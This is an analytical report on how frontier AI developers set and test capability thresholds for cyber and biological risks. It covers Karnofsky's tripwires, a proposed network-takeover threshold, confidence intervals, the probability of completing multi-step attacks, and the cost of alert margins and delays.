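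Karnofsky's *tripwires* are capabilities that a developer names in advance, promising to have certain safeguards in place if a model has those capabilities. If the safeguards aren't ready, the developer delays the model. Karnofsky reserves tripwires for dangers whose safeguards are hard to build and that could do enormous damage even after people respond. As a rough guide, the danger should carry a nontrivial chance of more than $100 billion of damage, or a substantial chance of more than $10 billion. These criteria tend to select all-or-nothing harms, since many gradual harms give people time to respond.

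Each tripwire comes with a *limit eval*, the hardest relevant test possible in principle. For biological weapons, the AI might have to guide an amateur all the way through a safe task as difficult as making such a weapon. This trial is slow and expensive, so developers can start with easier tests of what the full task requires. A model that fails one of these will probably fail the full task too. A model that passes the limit eval may still not be dangerous in the real world, but no practical test is left that could show it isn't. Karnofsky would then have the developer assume a strong possibility of danger and act on it.

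One of the six proposed tripwires, a dramatic increase in how many people a professional campaign can persuade per dollar, covers a gradual harm. Doubling or tripling that number doesn't cross any natural threshold, so where to put the tripwire is largely a judgment about how much influence is too much.

### A yes-or-no line for network attacks

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, acknowledges in *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) that cyber thresholds are hard to set and test. Anterola and colleagues propose a common series of thresholds for all companies. The lowest would require stronger safeguards if a model completely took over The Last Ones, AISI's simulated company network, even once. Each run would have a budget of 100 million tokens, and testers would fix the number of runs and the test software beforehand.

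The case for a yes-or-no line is partly practical. No model had finished the range before 2026, so the first completion marked a real change in ability. An outsider can easily check whether a model has ever finished, whereas companies could argue about why a 5% threshold wasn't 4% or 10%. Without a fixed test budget, a company could stay below the line by spending little on the test.

Anterola and colleagues worry that one lucky run could decide the result, so they apply the rule to the lower end of a confidence interval, which must be above zero. The interval is the range of success rates that fit the evidence reasonably well. For two successes in ten runs, their method (the Clopper–Pearson interval) gives about 3% to 56%.

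Requiring the lower end of the confidence interval to exceed zero adds no protection against luck. A model that has succeeded once cannot have a true success rate of zero, so any success puts the lower end above zero. For one success in ten runs, it is 0.25%. The rule is therefore the same as "any completion counts", which is defensible because one genuine completion proves that the model can do the task. A company that wanted protection against luck would have to choose a number above zero. For example, requiring the lower end to exceed 5% would take three successes in ten runs.

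A rule like that would take effect even later, which is the more serious problem. In the illustrative estimate by Anterola and colleagues, most of the damage that AI adds comes from phishing and other simple crimes, which need no takeover. They justify their threshold by the change in ability, not by this estimate, so there is no contradiction. But a threshold for complete takeovers would leave nearly all of that gradual harm unaddressed. It could also take effect too late to stop a skilled criminal who needs the model for only half of the steps.

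The lowest threshold has already lost much of its use for the leading models, which by December 2026 could take over a much harder network. It could still be useful for weaker models, including those that anyone can download. For the leading models, the higher thresholds matter more. These would cover finding and exploiting unknown software flaws, and breaking into well-defended networks. Anterola and colleagues describe an automated system, TitanCA, that found 203 confirmed, previously unknown flaws in open-source software. They count this as passing the threshold for discovery in such software, but not the one for intrusion. It makes sense to keep the two separate, because a system that finds flaws quickly may still be unable to complete an attack.

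### Why biology has no equivalent

A good test for a shared threshold would cover the whole attack, leave room for models to improve, and be trusted by more than one company. When Anterola and colleagues made their proposal in July 2026, a test called The Last Ones came close to meeting these conditions, but they found no biological test that met all three. The written biological tests mostly cover planning and laboratory knowledge. Anthropic's trials with experts come closer to covering the whole task, but nobody else can repeat them.

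One possible future threshold would use a simulation to combine expert estimates of AI's uplift at each stage. A model would cross the threshold if the 90th percentile of the results showed, say, a doubling of chain success. This is fairly cautious, because only a tenth of the simulations would need to show a doubling. The uplift would also have to come from acquisition, formulation and delivery, since better planning alone changes little. Nobody can apply this rule yet because the estimates for those three stages don't exist.

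The rule is meant for novices following known methods. It would suit trained scientists less well, because learning a piece of specialist knowledge they lack could raise their chances considerably, even without help at those three stages.

### One line for a graded harm

When harm rises gradually, a single threshold creates an artificial jump. Suppose a model does $10 million of damage a year for each point it scores on a 100-point test, and safeguards that halve the damage apply from 60 points. A model that scores 59 does $590 million of damage a year, and one that scores 60 does $300 million. A company would have a good reason to aim for 59, and five such models could do nearly $3 billion of damage a year without any reaching the threshold.

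It would be better to strengthen the safeguards gradually, for example by varying who can use a model and how closely the company watches them. Anterola and colleagues calculate that a developer with a model like Mythos Preview could keep the added cyber damage below $1 billion a year only by cutting attackers' effective access to about 1.5% of what an ordinary public release gives them. The figure is very rough because it depends on assumptions that they describe as uncited, but they do treat access as something a company can increase or reduce by degrees. Anthropic's verification programme already works somewhat like this, with three levels of access for security professionals.

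### No complete successes yet

When a harm is all-or-nothing, a clean test record can be falsely reassuring. Suppose a network attack has 32 equally hard steps and testers run the whole attack ten times.

| Success rate at each step | Chance of completing all 32 | Chance that ten runs show no completion |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.08% | 99% |
| 90% | 3.4% | 71% |
| 95% | 19% | 12% |
| 98% | 52% | 0.06% |

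At a 90% success rate per step, the test will probably show no completions. But an attacker who can make 100 independent attempts has a 97% chance of completing at least one. Only testing the steps separately would have revealed the danger.

An average over the steps isn't enough either. A model that always succeeds at 31 of 32 steps and always fails at the other averages 97%, but it will never complete the attack alone. Testers need to know which step the model is worst at, and whether a person or another tool could do it. If a criminal can buy that step for a few hundred dollars, the model's failure at it offers little protection.

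### Margins below the line

A threshold needs a margin because models improve between tests, and because attackers may spend more or use better tools than the testers did. Google sets alert thresholds, which are meant to flag a model that might reach a critical level before the next full assessment. If progress speeds up, the company can test more often or change the alert threshold. It can also update the threshold after an alert if it judges the risk acceptable and the model still far from the critical level. Updating the threshold is reasonable when the alert was premature, but the option also gives a company under commercial pressure an easy way to postpone action.

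Anthropic's early policy called for a sixfold buffer based on scale, so that tests would give warning well before a larger model became dangerous. In 2024 Anthropic admitted that its tests in one area had not been designed to establish this buffer and that its methods could not predict one with confidence. It considered the risk minimal while capabilities improved fairly smoothly with scale. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation of its assessment of misaligned AI that relevant capabilities and tendencies might change suddenly with scale.

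For a chain, it is better to set the safety margin on the success rate at each step than on the final success rate. In the ten-step example, a 1% limit on chain success corresponded to 63% success per step. A cautious company might set an alert at half that limit, 0.5%, but this lowers the per-step threshold only to 59%. If the next model improves by ten points at every step, it could go from below the alert to above the original limit. An alert at 53% per step would give one full generation of warning.

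OpenAI used another sort of margin with GPT-6 Astra by acting before it was sure the model had reached the Critical level. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) explains that on 7 August 2026 the company could not rule this out. It paused internal work with Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements and began monitoring all use of the model as an agent. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* concluded on 1 September that the model did meet the threshold. Waiting for that conclusion would have delayed the safeguards by 25 days.

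Margins also have drawbacks. Constantin puts the computing overhead of OpenAI's new monitoring at about 20%. Johnson (2026) reports in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* that in November Anthropic postponed the model by six weeks to work on safeguards, and that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the delay could be longer. A company that sets its threshold too low takes on such overhead and delays for models that pose little danger. Its staff may also stop taking alarms seriously. Leading models already beat experts on the main written virology test, so an alarm set at expert level would go off for all of them. Anterola and colleagues therefore don't use that score as a trigger.

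Karnofsky's principle is that safeguards should prevent more expected damage than they cost. If early safeguards cost $300 million and halve a 1% chance of a $100 billion disaster, they prevent $500 million of expected damage and are worth having. If the chance is only 0.4%, they prevent $200 million and are not worth having. For an all-or-nothing harm, nobody knows whether the chance is 1% or 0.4%, and years without a disaster would hardly help to tell which.

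The downside of a low threshold also depends on who loses access. Blocking models from cyber work hampers the people who find and repair security flaws, so safeguards that apply too early could leave networks easier to attack. Google recommends only moderate security against theft for models that help with cyber attacks, partly because automated defences and social adaptation could limit the harm. Defences against some biological weapons are much harder to build, so a wide margin is easier to justify for those weapons.
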